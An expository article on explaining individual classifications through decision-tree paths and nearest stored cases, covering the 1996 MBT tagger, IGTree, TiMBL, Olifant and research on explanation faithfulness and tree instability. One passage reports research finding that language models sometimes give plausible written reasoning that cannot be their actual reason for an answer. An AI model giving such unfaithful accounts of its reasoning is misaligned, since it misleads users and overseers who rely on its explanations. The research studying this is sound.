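# Explaining a single classification by its decision-tree path and its nearest stored examples

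## What it means to explain one classification

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed set. A spam filter labels a message as spam or not spam, and a part-of-speech tagger labels each word in a sentence as a noun, verb, adverb or other part of speech. Most classifiers learn from examples that people have already labelled. Explaining a classification means saying why a particular input got its label, which is easy for some kinds of classifier and very hard for others.

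Daelemans, Zavrel and colleagues (1996), in *MBT*, presented a part-of-speech tagger and listed "explanation capabilities" among its advantages. In one sentence of their conclusion, they suggest explaining a decision with "a path in the IGTree (with associated defaults)" and with the "nearest neighbors from which the decision was extrapolated". IGTree is their name for a decision tree built from the training examples. The paper's experiments measure accuracy, speed and memory, and do not test this suggestion. The idea has lasted, and van den Bosch, Risco Patón and colleagues (2025), in *Memory-based Language Models*, apply the same style of learning to predicting the next word and call the inner workings of their model "simple and fully transparent". The two papers share an author, Peter Berck.

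### Two ways to label the word "man"

On its own, "man" is more likely to be a noun than a verb, but after a pronoun the verb is more likely, as in *they man the boats*, an example from Daelemans and colleagues. A tagger needs the context as well as the word to tag both uses correctly.

It gets the context in the form of features, each of which is one property of the input. For a word already in its dictionary, the 1996 tagger uses four: the labels it has given to the two words before, the labels the dictionary allows for the word itself, and the labels the dictionary allows for the word after. A stored case is a training example kept in memory as a list of such values plus the correct label. Here are two stored cases and one new input, made up for illustration, on the assumption that the dictionary allows both noun and verb for all three words:

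| | Two words before | Word before | The word itself | Word after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored: "ship" in *they ship the goods* | none | pronoun | noun or verb | article | verb |
| Stored: "plan" in *a plan of action* | none | article | noun or verb | preposition | noun |
| New: "man" in *they man the boats* | none | pronoun | noun or verb | article | ? |

A memory-based learner keeps all its stored cases and labels a new input from the nearest, or most similar, ones. When several cases are equally near, the most frequent label among them wins. Zavrel and Daelemans stress in *Memory-Based Learning* that such a learner extracts no grammatical rules or decision trees from its examples. "Man" matches the stored "ship" case on every feature, so the learner labels it a verb. Because the features are labels rather than words, the evidence for "man" can come entirely from sentences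 that don't contain "man".

A decision tree classifies a case through a sequence of tests. At each node, the program looks at one feature and follows the branch for its value. The path is the route from the root to the node that supplies the label. IGTree tests the most informative feature first, which in this tagger is the word itself. Each node has a default label, the most frequent one among the training cases that reached it, which the program uses when no branch matches. In a tree built from a real corpus, the program might classify "man" by first finding that the word can be a noun or a verb, where the default is noun. It might then find that the next word is an article, where the default is verb, and that the previous word is a pronoun, where the label is verb and there is nothing left to test.

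Both of these explain one decision, not the tagger as a whole. Daelemans and colleagues remark that each case can be regarded as a very specific rule. On that view, the tagger in their first experiment has 100,000 rules, too many for anyone to read. One decision involves only a handful of them, which keeps the report short but also limits what a reader can learn from it. Someone who has seen the path for "man" after a pronoun has learned nothing about how the tagger treats "man" after an adverb.

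### Three questions behind "why this label?"

Someone who asks why the tagger labelled "man" a verb may want to know what the classifier computed. The answer is a list of the tests it applied, in order, or of the nearest stored cases and their distances. That list can be accurate and still leave out earlier steps that affected the result. The 1996 tagger drops a label from a word's dictionary entry if fewer than 10% of the word's occurrences carry it. If "man" is a verb less often than that in the training text, the dictionary lists only "noun", and the classifier never has to choose between the two. The path and the nearest cases would then be accurate but omit the step that decided the label. The explanation can also depend on how the tagger labelled the previous word. It chose "pronoun" for "they" in an earlier decision, possibly wrongly, so a full explanation of "man" would have to include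 one of "they".

Another kind of explanation identifies what would have been enough for this output. Perhaps the tagger gives every word that can be a noun or a verb the label "verb" after a pronoun, whatever else surrounds it. The pronoun and the word's ambiguity would then form a sufficient reason, meaning a set of feature values that fixes the output regardless of the other features. The article after "man" would be unnecessary, even though the program tested it. The tagger does not compute sufficient reasons. They depend only on which inputs get which labels, so they are the same for any two classifiers that agree on every input, even if one follows a decision tree and the other searches a memory, and the records of their computations therefore differ.

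Different explanations may also convince different people. A linguist may immediately accept "there is a pronoun in front of it" but find an example sentence about shipping goods unconvincing, while someone who doesn't know grammar may react the other way. Only experiments on readers can establish what convinces them.

### Faithful and after-the-fact explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) provides the standard terms for distinguishing an explanation's accuracy from its persuasiveness. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation that is plausible but not faithful the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, reads a sensible-sounding reason, and assumes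 the program based its prediction on that reason.

They therefore argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could tell what the model was really doing would not need the explanation. Even if explanations help people make better decisions, that does not prove they are faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever its answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

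An after-the-fact explanation is produced by a separate procedure that the classifier did not use in deciding. Jacovi and Goldberg's example is a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote and attached to a model that has already made its prediction. The generated text may be correct, but nothing in the way it is produced ensures that.

Language models can give convincing reasons that cannot be the real reasons for their answers. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason step by step about whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Separately, they asked the reverse. The model answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts. In the printed example, it reasoned correctly that a place in the Northern Hemisphere cannot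 be south of a place in the Southern. By the same argument, the answer to the reversed question is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. The printed reasoning this time was that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents. Each explanation seems plausible on its own, but they cannot both report a rule that the model was following.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested models on 4,834 such pairs of questions. The share they flagged as unfaithful ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, so the problem affects some answers, not all written reasoning. They are cautious about the cause because they measured behaviour, not internal computation. Rewording a question might lead the model to recall different facts and reason faithfully from them. However, they also found traces of the bias inside the models before the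 reasoning began, which is evidence against that explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn that the claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" has to be verified like any other, and this applies to decision trees and searches through stored cases too. People had made the same claim about the attention weights of neural networks before later work cast doubt on it. A tree, at least, is easy to verify, since anyone can redo the tests on the path by hand and see whether they end at the label. Large language models are much harder to verify. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on the subject, researchers cannot observe the decision process directly, so they use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and give results that vary with the task and the model.

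Some of those assumptions fit simple classifiers badly. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature assumes two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently must be unfaithful. If a decision tree and a search of stored examples agree on every input, exact records of how each one works will still differ. The method that produced those records would fail this test even though both records are true, because the test confuses what a classifier computed with which outputs it gives.

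### Printed rules and cited precedents

Both halves of the 1996 proposal had a long history. Even the phrase had appeared in the title of a 1977 paper by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems*. Their example was MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on infections using several hundred if-then rules taken from specialists. In the revised version, *Methods for Generating Explanations*, the same four authors wrote that where the rules show adequately why the program acted, "an explanation can simply entail printing each rule". In one consultation, MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints its current goal of determining the organism's category, then the three facts it has already established about the organism, then the rule that needs the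 fourth. The doctor can then type HOW about any established fact, and gets either the rule that produced it or a reminder that the doctor supplied it. To support these answers, the program stored a record of every rule it had tried, including those that failed and why. Scott and colleagues also separated general questions about MYCIN's medical knowledge from questions about one consultation, and they expected most users to ask the second kind.

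The use of nearest cases comes from case-based reasoning, in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving old ones. *Compare and Contrast* (Ashley and Rissland, 1987) describes HYPO, a program that argued trade secret disputes from precedent. In its worked example, a manufacturer, Crown, sues a competitor for copying a device whose details Crown had disclosed to outsiders. HYPO first argues for the competitor, citing *Midland-Ross*, where a company that had disclosed its secrets lost. It then responds for Crown that the company in *Midland-Ross* had told 100 outsiders and Crown only a few, and cites *Data General*, where the plaintiff had told 6,000 and still won. Finally, it replies for the competitor that those 6,000 had agreed to keep the secret. The court in the real dispute also relied on *Midland-Ross*.

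By the time the tagger appeared, precedents had become a selling point for case-based systems. Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, argued that neural networks could not explain their decisions, and that rule-based systems could explain theirs only by citing rules that a user might not understand or accept. A case-based system, he argued, could show prior cases as "compelling support". Leake made this argument under the heading of user acceptance, and it concerns what convinces people. HYPO's citations were also arguments, which the system could compose for either side on demand.

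In a memory-based learner, the cases themselves produce the label. The program already finds the nearest cases and follows a path through the decision tree in order to classify, so the approach seemed to offer both kinds of explanation with no extra work beyond printing them. Nobody has to write rules, as for MYCIN, or train a second model to compose reasons.

Tree paths and nearest examples are each practical explanations by themselves. It is less clear that they are practical together, since Daelemans and colleagues built IGTree to avoid searching the stored cases. In their comparison, with 100,000 training words and 10,000 test words, the full search took 49 minutes 45 seconds and 977 kilobytes. IGTree took 29 seconds and 35 kilobytes, with the same accuracy of 96.0%. Much of the saving comes from leaving out feature values that the tree does not need to determine the label, so one cannot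 recover whole cases from it. Showing neighbours therefore requires keeping the full memory as well and searching it, which took about 0.3 seconds a word on the machine of the time, or would take about six seconds with two million stored words. That is acceptable for an occasional question. TiMBL, the software package that grew out of this work, has options for inspecting the nearest cases, according to Launchpad's *Binary package “timbl” in ubuntu trusty*. Storing the full distribution of labels at every tree node is necessary for printing those distributions but otherwise wastes memory, according to the program's manual page, Debian's *timbl(1)*.

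Two gaps in the proposal matter more than the resources it needs. First, a printed list of neighbours does not explain how similarity was measured or why that measure was the right one. Rissland (2006) observed that few systems could explain a classification through past examples, and that fewer still could explain and justify their similarity measure. Second, if the fast version of the tagger uses IGTree to choose the label and a separate search to fetch the nearest cases, those cases played no part in the decision, and showing them is an after-the-fact explanation.

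## The path through the tree as an explanation

How much a path explains depends on how the program chose the tests and how much of the tree it kept. IGTree fixes the order of the tests before it builds the tree, ranking the features by how much information each one alone gives about the label.

### Ranking the features

The ranking rests on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If $p(c)$ is the share of training cases with label $c$, the entropy of the labels is

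$$H(C) = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log_2 p(c)$$

This is zero when every case has the same label, and it rises as the labels become more numerous and more evenly spread. The information gain of a feature is the average fall in entropy once the program knows the feature's value:

$$G(f) = H(C) - \sum_{v} P(v)\,H(C \mid v)$$

Here $P(v)$ is the share of cases with value $v$, and $H(C \mid v)$ is the entropy of the labels among those cases alone.

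*IGTree* (Daelemans, van den Bosch and Weijters, 1997) uses a toy dataset of twelve objects: three nuts, three keys, two screws, two pens and two pairs of scissors. The features are size, shape and number of holes, and the entropy of the labels is 2.29 bits. Six objects have one hole (three nuts, two keys and a pen), and the entropy within that group is 1.46. Three have no holes (two screws and a pen) and three have two holes (two pairs of scissors and a key), with an entropy of 0.92 in each group. The weighted average is 0.5 × 1.46 + 0.25 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.92 = 1.19, so the number of holes has a gain of 2.29 − 1.19 = 1.10. Shape has a gain of 0.90 and size 0.75.

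Information gain overrates features with many values. The software guide by Daelemans, Zavrel and colleagues (2003), *TiMBL*, gives the example of a patient number in hospital records, which identifies every past patient perfectly and is no help with the next one. Gain ratio corrects for this by dividing the gain by the entropy of the feature's own values:

$$GR(f) = \frac{G(f)}{-\sum_{v} P(v)\,\log_2 P(v)}$$

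Suppose each of the twelve objects also had its own serial number. The serial number's gain would be the full 2.29 bits, which would put it at the top of the tree. Its gain ratio would be 2.29 / 3.58 = 0.64, below size (0.77) and the number of holes (0.74) but still above shape (0.61). The correction is therefore only partial, and the TiMBL guide notes that gain ratio still favours features with more values. Among the real features, plain gain puts the number of holes first and size last, while gain ratio puts size first.

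### Building the tree and searching it

IGTree starts with all the stored cases at the root, where it records their most frequent label as the default. It then splits the cases by their value on the top-ranked feature and makes a node for each group, with its own default label. It splits each of those groups on the second feature, and so on down the ranking, so every node at a given depth tests the same feature.

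The program stops splitting a group when all its cases have the same label or when no features remain. If no features remain, it assigns the group's most frequent label. Finally, it prunes the tree by deleting any end node whose label matches the default of the node above. This cannot change the label an input gets, because an input that finds no branch at a node receives that node's default.

To classify a new input, the program starts at the root and looks for a branch that matches the input's value on the first feature. It follows that branch and repeats the process with the next feature until it reaches an end node, then returns that node's label. If no branch matches at some node, it stops there and returns that node's default label, even if the input would have matched many stored cases on later features.

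For the 1996 tagger, Daelemans and colleagues measured a gain of 0.82 for the word itself, 0.23 for the word after, 0.22 for the word before and 0.06 for the word before that. Paths vary in length because the program tests only as much context as necessary. In two million words of the *Wall Street Journal*, 24% of the running words had only one possible label in the dictionary, and their paths will usually have a single test. A word missing from the dictionary goes to a second tree, which tests the word's last letter first, so its path report is mostly about spelling.

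### A path for "man"

Suppose the tagger has reached "man" in *they man the boats* and has already labelled "they" a pronoun. Before pruning, the path might look like this, with the tests in their real order but with invented counts.

| Test passed | Training cases left | Default label |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100,000 | noun |
| The word can be a noun or a verb, more often a noun | 6,000 (4,500 nouns, 1,500 verbs) | noun |
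| The next word is an article | 500 (380 verbs, 120 nouns) | verb |
| The word before is a pronoun | 90 (all verbs) | verb |

The program stops there because the remaining cases all have the same label, so it never tests the fourth feature. The default labels show where the answer changed, which a list of tests alone would not. In this tree, the test for the article changed the answer from noun to verb, and the test for the pronoun confirmed it.

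In *please man the boats*, the word before *man* is an interjection. If no training case combined an interjection with the two earlier values, the program finds no branch and returns the default, verb, which is supported by 380 of 500 cases. In *the man the crew feared*, the word before *man* is an article. If the training cases with that value are all nouns, the path has a third step and the label changes back to noun.

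Pruning keeps the branch for an article, because its label conflicts with the default above it, and removes the branch for a pronoun, because its label agrees. The report for *they man the boats* therefore ends one row earlier, at 380 verbs out of 500, with the remark that no branch matched "pronoun". This is the same evidence as for *please man the boats*, so the reader can't tell that *they man the boats* had ninety unanimous precedents and the other sentence had none. The explanation also loses the pronoun, which is the clue a linguist would probably name.

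Daelemans and colleagues print the full and pruned trees for the toy dataset in the TiMBL guide, and the counts show the same loss. In the full tree, a large object with no holes leads to one stored case, a pen. In the pruned tree, the path stops at "large", where the cases are two pens, two pairs of scissors and a key. The label is still "pen", but it now appears to come from a tie between pens and scissors.

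### What compression saves and what it costs

In the 1996 comparison, IGTree matched the 96.0% accuracy of IB1-IG while using far less time and memory. IB1-IG searches all the stored cases and weights each mismatch by information gain. Daelemans and colleagues also tried an unweighted search, which counts a mismatch on any feature equally. It labelled only 92.5% of the words correctly.

The feature weights therefore produced the improvement in accuracy by removing almost half of the errors, and the tree kept that accuracy at about 4% of the size. The two methods were equally accurate but may have made different mistakes. These figures exclude unknown words. In a fuller test, with two million training words and the tagger relying on its own earlier decisions, IGTree scored 96.7% on known words, 90.6% on unknown words and 96.4% overall.

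Daelemans and colleagues call the compression lossless in their 1997 paper, but only in the sense that the tree can reproduce the labels of its training cases. Its nodes record neither the number nor the identity of the cases behind a default label, so the original IGTree could have printed the first and last columns of the table above, but not the middle one. TiMBL, the later software, can store the counts. They also note in the 1997 paper that the program could keep every feature value by continuing to split after the label is settled, though this would lose much of the compression.

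The same limit applies to Olifant, the 2025 language model built on TiMBL. Van den Bosch and colleagues write that when it runs as an IGTree, "only the next-word distribution and the depth of the path can be shown". Olifant tests the preceding words in a fixed order, nearest first, so a depth of two means that the last two words matched something in the training text and the path did not continue to the third. The reader can reconstruct every test from the depth, but cannot see which training sentences the prediction was based on.

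The distribution also becomes vaguer. In IGTree mode, Olifant's predictions contain a median of 13 candidate words and a mean of 356. A slower mode, which keeps the whole tree and searches for similar cases once the path fails, has a median of 6 and a mean of 87.5. Van den Bosch and colleagues attribute the difference to IGTree's stopping higher in the tree, where each node covers more cases. As in the "man" example, a pruned path ends early and gives the distribution for a broader group of cases than the input matched.

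### Trees that choose a new test at each node

Most decision trees don't test attributes in a fixed order. C4.5, a standard program by Ross Quinlan, and its commercial successor C5.0 recalculate the gain at every node, using only the cases that have reached it.

Among the toy objects without holes, size perfectly separates the two small screws from the large pen, but shape does not. C4.5 would therefore test size right after the number of holes and identify the pen in two tests. IGTree follows the order of plain gain, so it has to test shape before size and needs three tests.

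C4.5's report is shorter in this case, and each test in it was the most informative one for the remaining cases. But its reports are harder to compare with one another, because inputs that give different results on the first test may then be tested on different features. To see why the program tested size here, a reader would also need the gains calculated at that node. For IGTree, the one-line ranking of the features answers this question for every input.

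C5.0 can also put several values on one branch, an option that Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel turned on for their experiments in *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*. A line in the report might then read "the word before is a pronoun or a proper noun", and the reader would not know which of the two the evidence came from.

These programs also prune differently from IGTree, which deletes only branches that agree with the default. C5.0 deletes branches that it estimates will cause more errors on new inputs than they prevent, and by default it avoids branches that would hold a single case. Its path can therefore end at a node whose label is wrong for some training cases that reached it, so the explanation gives a generalisation that leaves out the exceptions. Daelemans and colleagues argue that this is a poor trade-off for language, where exceptions tend to come in small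 families that help to label new words.

The 1997 experiments on pronouncing Dutch words fit that argument. C4.5 predicted the correct sound for 97.03% of letters without pruning and 96.21% with pruning, and IGTree did so for 97.07%.

### Another tree for the same input

In the 1996 tagger, the following word had a gain of 0.23 and the preceding word had 0.22. The 1997 paper repeated the tagging experiment, again with 100,000 training cases, but used gain ratio. The preceding word then scored 0.23 and the following word 0.21, which reversed the order of the two tests. This is probably because gain ratio penalises features with more values. The preceding word has one of 44 definite labels, whereas the following word has one of 419 combinations of possible labels.

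If the tree tested the preceding word first, the pronoun would probably change the label of "man" from noun to verb, and the article would only confirm it. Pruning would then delete the article's branch instead of the pronoun's. One tree's explanation would be "noun or verb, followed by an article", and the other's would be "noun or verb, preceded by a pronoun". Both would accurately record how their tree labelled "man", but they would share no contextual evidence.

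Daelemans and colleagues warn in the TiMBL guide that when gains are close, a slightly different weighting can produce "a completely different tree", and that many labels may change as a result. The toy dataset shows the effect on a large, compact object with no holes, which is not among its twelve examples. The tree ordered by plain gain labels it a screw, while the tree ordered by gain ratio labels it a pen. Close gains also hurt accuracy. In English hyphenation, where the gains all lay between 0.013 and 0.093, IGTree scored 94.53% and an unweighted search of the stored cases scored 95.30%.

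This kind of instability is rare with a fixed order, because each gain is an average over the whole training set. A few new cases will hardly change it, and they won't displace the tagger's first test, which has a gain of 0.82. If two gains do change rank, however, the order changes in every path. In C4.5 or C5.0, a changed test affects only the part of the tree below it, but changes can happen at many more nodes, and the tests at lower nodes are chosen using very few cases.

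How often ordinary trees change depends on how much the data changes. *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations* (2026) measures the instability of a classifier's output under different disturbances. Its decision tree had a mean instability of only 0.002 when one training case was missing. The figure was 0.317 with bootstrap resampling, which draws a new training set at random from the old one, repeating some cases and leaving out others. Path reports must be at least this unstable, because the report changes whenever the label does, and the path can change even when the label doesn't.

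The tests in a tree can change a good deal while its predictions remain stable. *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) compared ordinary decision trees with single trees designed to represent a forest of trees. Over 20 repetitions, the ordinary trees always used the two features that the forest used most and never the two it used least, but which of the other features they used varied considerably. Their predictions were still about as stable as those of the representative trees.

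Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, found much worse agreement. They grew 20 trees with different random seeds on each of 127 software engineering datasets and used them to predict a quality score for 12,700 test cases in all. They counted the trees as agreeing on a case if the spread of their predictions was below 35% of the spread in the data. The trees agreed on 2.9% of the cases with the default settings and 13.7% with improved settings, though their structure varied about as much with either. Rayegan and colleagues conclude that nobody should read too much into the features of a single tree, because other runs use different features yet lead to the same recommendations.

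Those percentages are weak evidence about a tagger, because each tree learned from only 20 or 50 labelled examples and the random seed affected which ones. The warning about features applies better to a tagger. A path accurately describes what one tree did, even if the tree is unstable, but instability undermines the inference readers naturally make from "the program tested the next word" to "the next word is what makes this a verb".

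The usual remedy for this instability is to train many trees on random parts of the data and classify by majority vote. In the November 2026 experiments, this lowered the instability under bootstrap resampling from 0.317 to 0.125, but raised the instability from leaving out a single case from 0.002 to 0.013. It also means that no single path explains the classification, because each tree has its own.

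Another option is to keep one tree and choose it for stability. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) describes such a method and compares it with CART, another standard tree-building program. The trees CART built from half of a dataset and from all of it were 11.21% apart, where 100% is the greatest possible distance between two trees of depth four. The trees built by the stability-seeking method were 0.18% apart. The paper argues that a physician who has been using the first tree will trust the second more readily if the two look alike.

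It is also possible to measure the problem for one input at a time. *Decomposing Observational Multiplicity in Decision Trees* (2026) defines the structural regret of an input $x$ as

$$R^{\text{struct}}(x) = \text{Var}_{T}\big(\hat{p}(x;T)\big)$$

where $\hat{p}(x;T)$ is the prediction of tree $T$ for that input, and the variance is taken over the different trees that the learning program might have built. To estimate it, one resamples the training data many times, builds a tree from each sample and compares the predictions. The same procedure could also count how many of those trees test the same features on the way to the label, and a tagger could print that figure next to the path.

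## The nearest stored cases as an explanation

The list of nearest cases does not depend on the order of the features, because IB1-IG compares every feature and adds up the weights of those that differ. To check the result by hand, a reader needs the feature weights and the voting rule as well as the cases.

### The distance between two cases

For an input $X$ and a stored case $Y$ with $n$ features, the weighted overlap distance is

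$$\Delta(X,Y)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta(x_i,y_i)$$

where $\delta$ is 0 if the two values are the same and 1 if they differ, and $w_i$ is the feature weight, usually information gain or gain ratio.

An example is "man" in *please man the boats*, where the preceding word, "please", is an interjection. The stored cases below are invented, but the weights are the information gains of the 1996 tagger. The dictionary lists "send" only as a verb.

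| Stored case | Features that differ from the input | Distance | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ship" in *they ship the goods* | word before | 0.22 | verb |
| "plan" in *a plan of action* | word before, word after | 0.22 + 0.23 = 0.45 | noun |
| "send" in *please send the bill* | the word itself | 0.82 | verb |

"Ship" is nearest, so the program labels "man" a verb. "Ship" and "send" each match the input on three of the four features and would tie if all mismatches counted equally, but "send" differs on the feature with the largest weight. Someone who saw the list without the weights might well wonder why *please send the bill* comes last when it looks so much like the input.

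A single weight can determine which cases are eligible. Zavrel and Daelemans trained a program to classify whether a phrase belongs to the verb or to the noun before it, as in *I ate pizza with a fork* and *I ate pizza with cheese*. The preposition had a weight of 0.10, and the verb, the noun before the preposition and the noun after it each had a weight of 0.03. A stored case that shares only the preposition is at distance 0.09, and one that shares everything except the preposition is at 0.10. As long as the memory holds any case with "with", every neighbour of "ate pizza with fork" will contain "with". Collins and Brooks had built the same restriction into a statistical model after testing which combinations of words helped. Both methods scored 84.1%.

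### Votes, ties and the meaning of k

Votes among equally near cases are common, because four features that either match or don't can produce at most 16 different distances. If the nearest case has one mismatch, the tied group usually includes every stored case that matches on the other three features, whatever its value on the fourth.

Nearest-neighbour programs have a setting, $k$, for how many neighbours to use. In most of them $k$ counts cases, but in TiMBL it counts distances, so $k=1$ means all the cases at the smallest distance. Daelemans and colleagues say in the TiMBL guide that "k-nearest distances" would arguably be a better name.

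Their tutorial shows how much the size of the nearest group can vary. The program predicts which of five endings a Dutch noun takes in its diminutive form, using the stress and sounds of its last three syllables. For a noun that sounds like *bruid* (bride), it prints four neighbours at a distance of 0.0428446, which in ordinary spelling would include *ruit* (pane) and *fluit* (flute). They differ from the input only in the consonants before the vowel, and their distance equals the weight printed for that feature. For another noun, apparently *faun*, the nearest group has 63 votes, 43 for the ending *-tje* and 20 for *-etje*. Here the vote count is a more useful explanation than the cases themselves, because 63 cases are too many to read and showing only two or three that agree with the output would hide the 20 that don't.

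If two labels tie, TiMBL adds the cases at the next distance. If they are still tied, it chooses the label that is more frequent in the whole training set, and if the frequencies are also equal, the label that came first in the training file. Then the neighbours alone do not explain the label, so an accurate report has to include the rule that broke the tie. Ties were rare in the tutorial, occurring for 5 of 950 test words.

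A larger $k$ brings in more distant cases. In *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning*, Daelemans and colleagues found that increasing $k$ lowered accuracy in three of their four language tasks. In the task of deciding where a phrase belongs, accuracy fell from 83.5% with $k=1$ to 75.2% with $k=3$. They also found that predictions were less accurate when the nearest case was farther away, so the distance is worth printing as a rough guide to reliability.

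Overlap distance treats all mismatches on a feature alike. TiMBL can instead count two values as similar if they tend to occur with the same labels, so that *n* is closer to *m* than to *p*. With $k=5$, this raised accuracy on the Dutch endings to 97.6%, from 96.3% for weighted overlap with $k=1$. However, it also makes the explanation harder to check, because a reader can no longer calculate a distance by spotting mismatches and needs a table of similarities between sounds.

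### A wrong prediction by Olifant

Olifant, the language model of van den Bosch and colleagues, applies the same method to ordinary text. Each stored case is four consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training text, labelled with the token that follows. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe Olifant's best accuracy as approaching that of GPT-2, a neural language model from 2019. A curve they fitted to their results gives about 31% of next tokens correct after training on five billion tokens. Buijse (2025), in *The Predictability-Diversity Trade-Off in Language Modeling*, also found GPT-2 more accurate than TiMBL, though TiMBL used a richer vocabulary.

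Their published example of an explanation starts from "membrane was synthesized", which is four tokens because the program splits the last word into "synthes" and "ized". The test text continued with "through", but Olifant predicted "by". It based this prediction on 20 stored cases, all at the same distance. Each matches the two pieces of "synthesized" but neither of the earlier words. "By" is by far the most frequent label among the 20, and "through" does not appear.

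The number of matching tokens overstates the evidence. Two of the four context tokens match, but together they form one word, so Olifant predicted what follows "synthesized" without using anything before it.

This mode of Olifant follows the tree until the path fails and then searches all the cases below that node. Any case with "was synthesized" would have been nearer than these 20, and so would any with "membrane" in the right place. There were none, so the 20 must be every case of "synthesized" in the memory. "Through" had never followed "synthesized" in the training text, so no change to the weights or the voting could have made Olifant choose it from these cases. "By" is also good English here, and it counts as an error only because the test text has a different word.

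Other errors occur even though the right case is in memory. When van den Bosch and colleagues tested Olifant on the same text they had trained it on, it still got 3.7% of the tokens wrong. The right case was stored at distance zero, but the same four tokens had also occurred with other continuations, which won the vote or a random tie-break. A reader can tell from the neighbours whether the right case was outvoted, which calls for a wider context, or missing, which calls for more training text.

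Missing candidates seem to be the much more common problem. With 100 million training tokens, this mode of Olifant gave the correct next token a nonzero probability only 41.9% of the time. Its accuracy at that size is about 23% according to the fitted curve, which would mean that the correct token was absent in roughly three quarters of the errors.

The list of neighbours does not show which documents they came from. Van den Bosch and colleagues propose storing an identifier with each case, in a hidden bottom level of the tree, so that a user could trace "by" to particular places in the texts. This would work only in the modes that keep whole cases. The description of a chatbot version, *OLIFANT EduFineweb Chatbot*, advertises references to specific training examples for every prediction, yet all three of its models use IGTree, which does not keep those examples. A comment in the sample code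 names IB1, the full search, but the code sets the option for IGTree.

### Deleting a case and classifying again

Deleting a displayed case and classifying the input again shows directly whether that case affected the label. In the *please man the boats* example, which has only three cases in memory, deleting "ship" leaves "plan" as the nearest case, and the label changes from verb to noun. Deleting "send" does not change the label.

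For a neural network, the same experiment requires retraining without the example or estimating the result. A memory-based learner needs no retraining because its model is the stored cases themselves. Deleting a case gives the classifier that would have existed without it, apart from a small correction to the weights. TiMBL already does something similar to test its accuracy. It removes each case from memory in turn and classifies it using all the others, without rebuilding the classifier each time.

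The result is exact but easy to misread when many cases agree. Deleting any one of the 43 cases that voted for *-tje* leaves at least 42 votes against 20, so the test shows no effect for any of them, although together they decided the label. Deleting cases in groups reveals their joint effect. If the winning label has $a$ votes in the nearest group and the runner-up has $b$, with $b$ above zero, then deleting $a-b$ of the winning cases produces a tie and deleting one more changes the label. For *faun*, it takes 23 deletions to produce a tie and 24 to change the label. If the nearest cases are unanimous, all of them must be deleted before the cases at the next distance can vote, and those may well have the same label.

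For "synthesized", deleting one of the cases labelled "by" would not change the prediction, because "by" won so clearly. Deleting all of them would change it, but not to "through" as long as any of the other neighbours remained.

Every stored case contributes to the weights, so strictly the test should recalculate them after each deletion, which only means reducing a few counts by one. As with the order of tests in IGTree, a single case will hardly ever matter, but enough deletions could reverse the order of the tagger's two closest weights, 0.22 and 0.23, and a different group of cases might then decide the label.

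More importantly, the cases that are not on the list also helped produce the result, because they set the weights that made the listed ones nearest. Their combined effect can be large. In the Dutch diminutive task, weighting the features by gain ratio raised accuracy from 88.4% to 96.3%. Deleting a displayed case tests its vote, but is little help in judging whether the distance was sensible. Daelemans and colleagues point out that because the program rates each feature separately, an informative feature that appears twice in the data counts double and can dominate the distance. The list would then accurately show which cases the program used, even though they were the wrong ones to use.

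### Which cases to show

The nearest cases are the obvious ones to display because their labels determine the classification, but they are not always the most convincing. In *Explanation oriented retrieval*, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues argued that a case between the input and the class boundary, where the label changes, gives stronger support.

Cummins and Bridge (2006), in *KLEOR*, explain the idea using the example of a friend who thinks you are too drunk to drive. She could mention someone of your sex and weight who had eaten and drunk as much as you and was over the limit. If she doesn't know of anyone exactly like you, her best choice is someone similar who had drunk less and was still over the limit, because you should then be over it too. To argue that you are under the limit, she would look for someone similar who had drunk more than you and was still under it.

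In Doyle and colleagues' method, an expert specifies in advance which differences strengthen a case, for every feature and every label. Cummins and Bridge report that another expert compared the method's results with the nearest neighbours for nine inputs and preferred the case closer to the boundary for eight of them. For the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the input.

Cummins and Bridge wanted to avoid the work of specifying all this. The simplest version of their method finds the nearest case with a different label, then displays the case with the predicted label that is most similar to it. They tested it on records of 127 people who had been drinking in Dublin pubs one evening in 2005, with their weight, sex, drinks, hours of drinking, last meal and breathalyser result. They then asked 30 staff and students which of two cases better convinced them of a prediction. Twenty-seven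 preferred the case chosen by the simple method, and two preferred the case chosen by the expert-designed method.

That is good evidence about what people find convincing, but Cummins and Bridge showed people only correct predictions. Their method picks a real stored case after the classifier has chosen a label, so it will also look for the most persuasive precedent when the label is wrong. They are open about this aim, and distinguish justifying an answer from showing how the system found it. The classifier in their experiment used the three nearest cases, and the displayed case may not be one of them. If it isn't, deleting it would leave the label unchanged.

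The argument also relies on the features having a direction, as when drinking more alcohol makes someone more likely to be over the limit. Word classes such as pronoun and article have no such order. A program could apply the same selection rule to the tagger's cases, but the result would lack the "even someone who drank less" reasoning that makes the drink-driving example persuasive.

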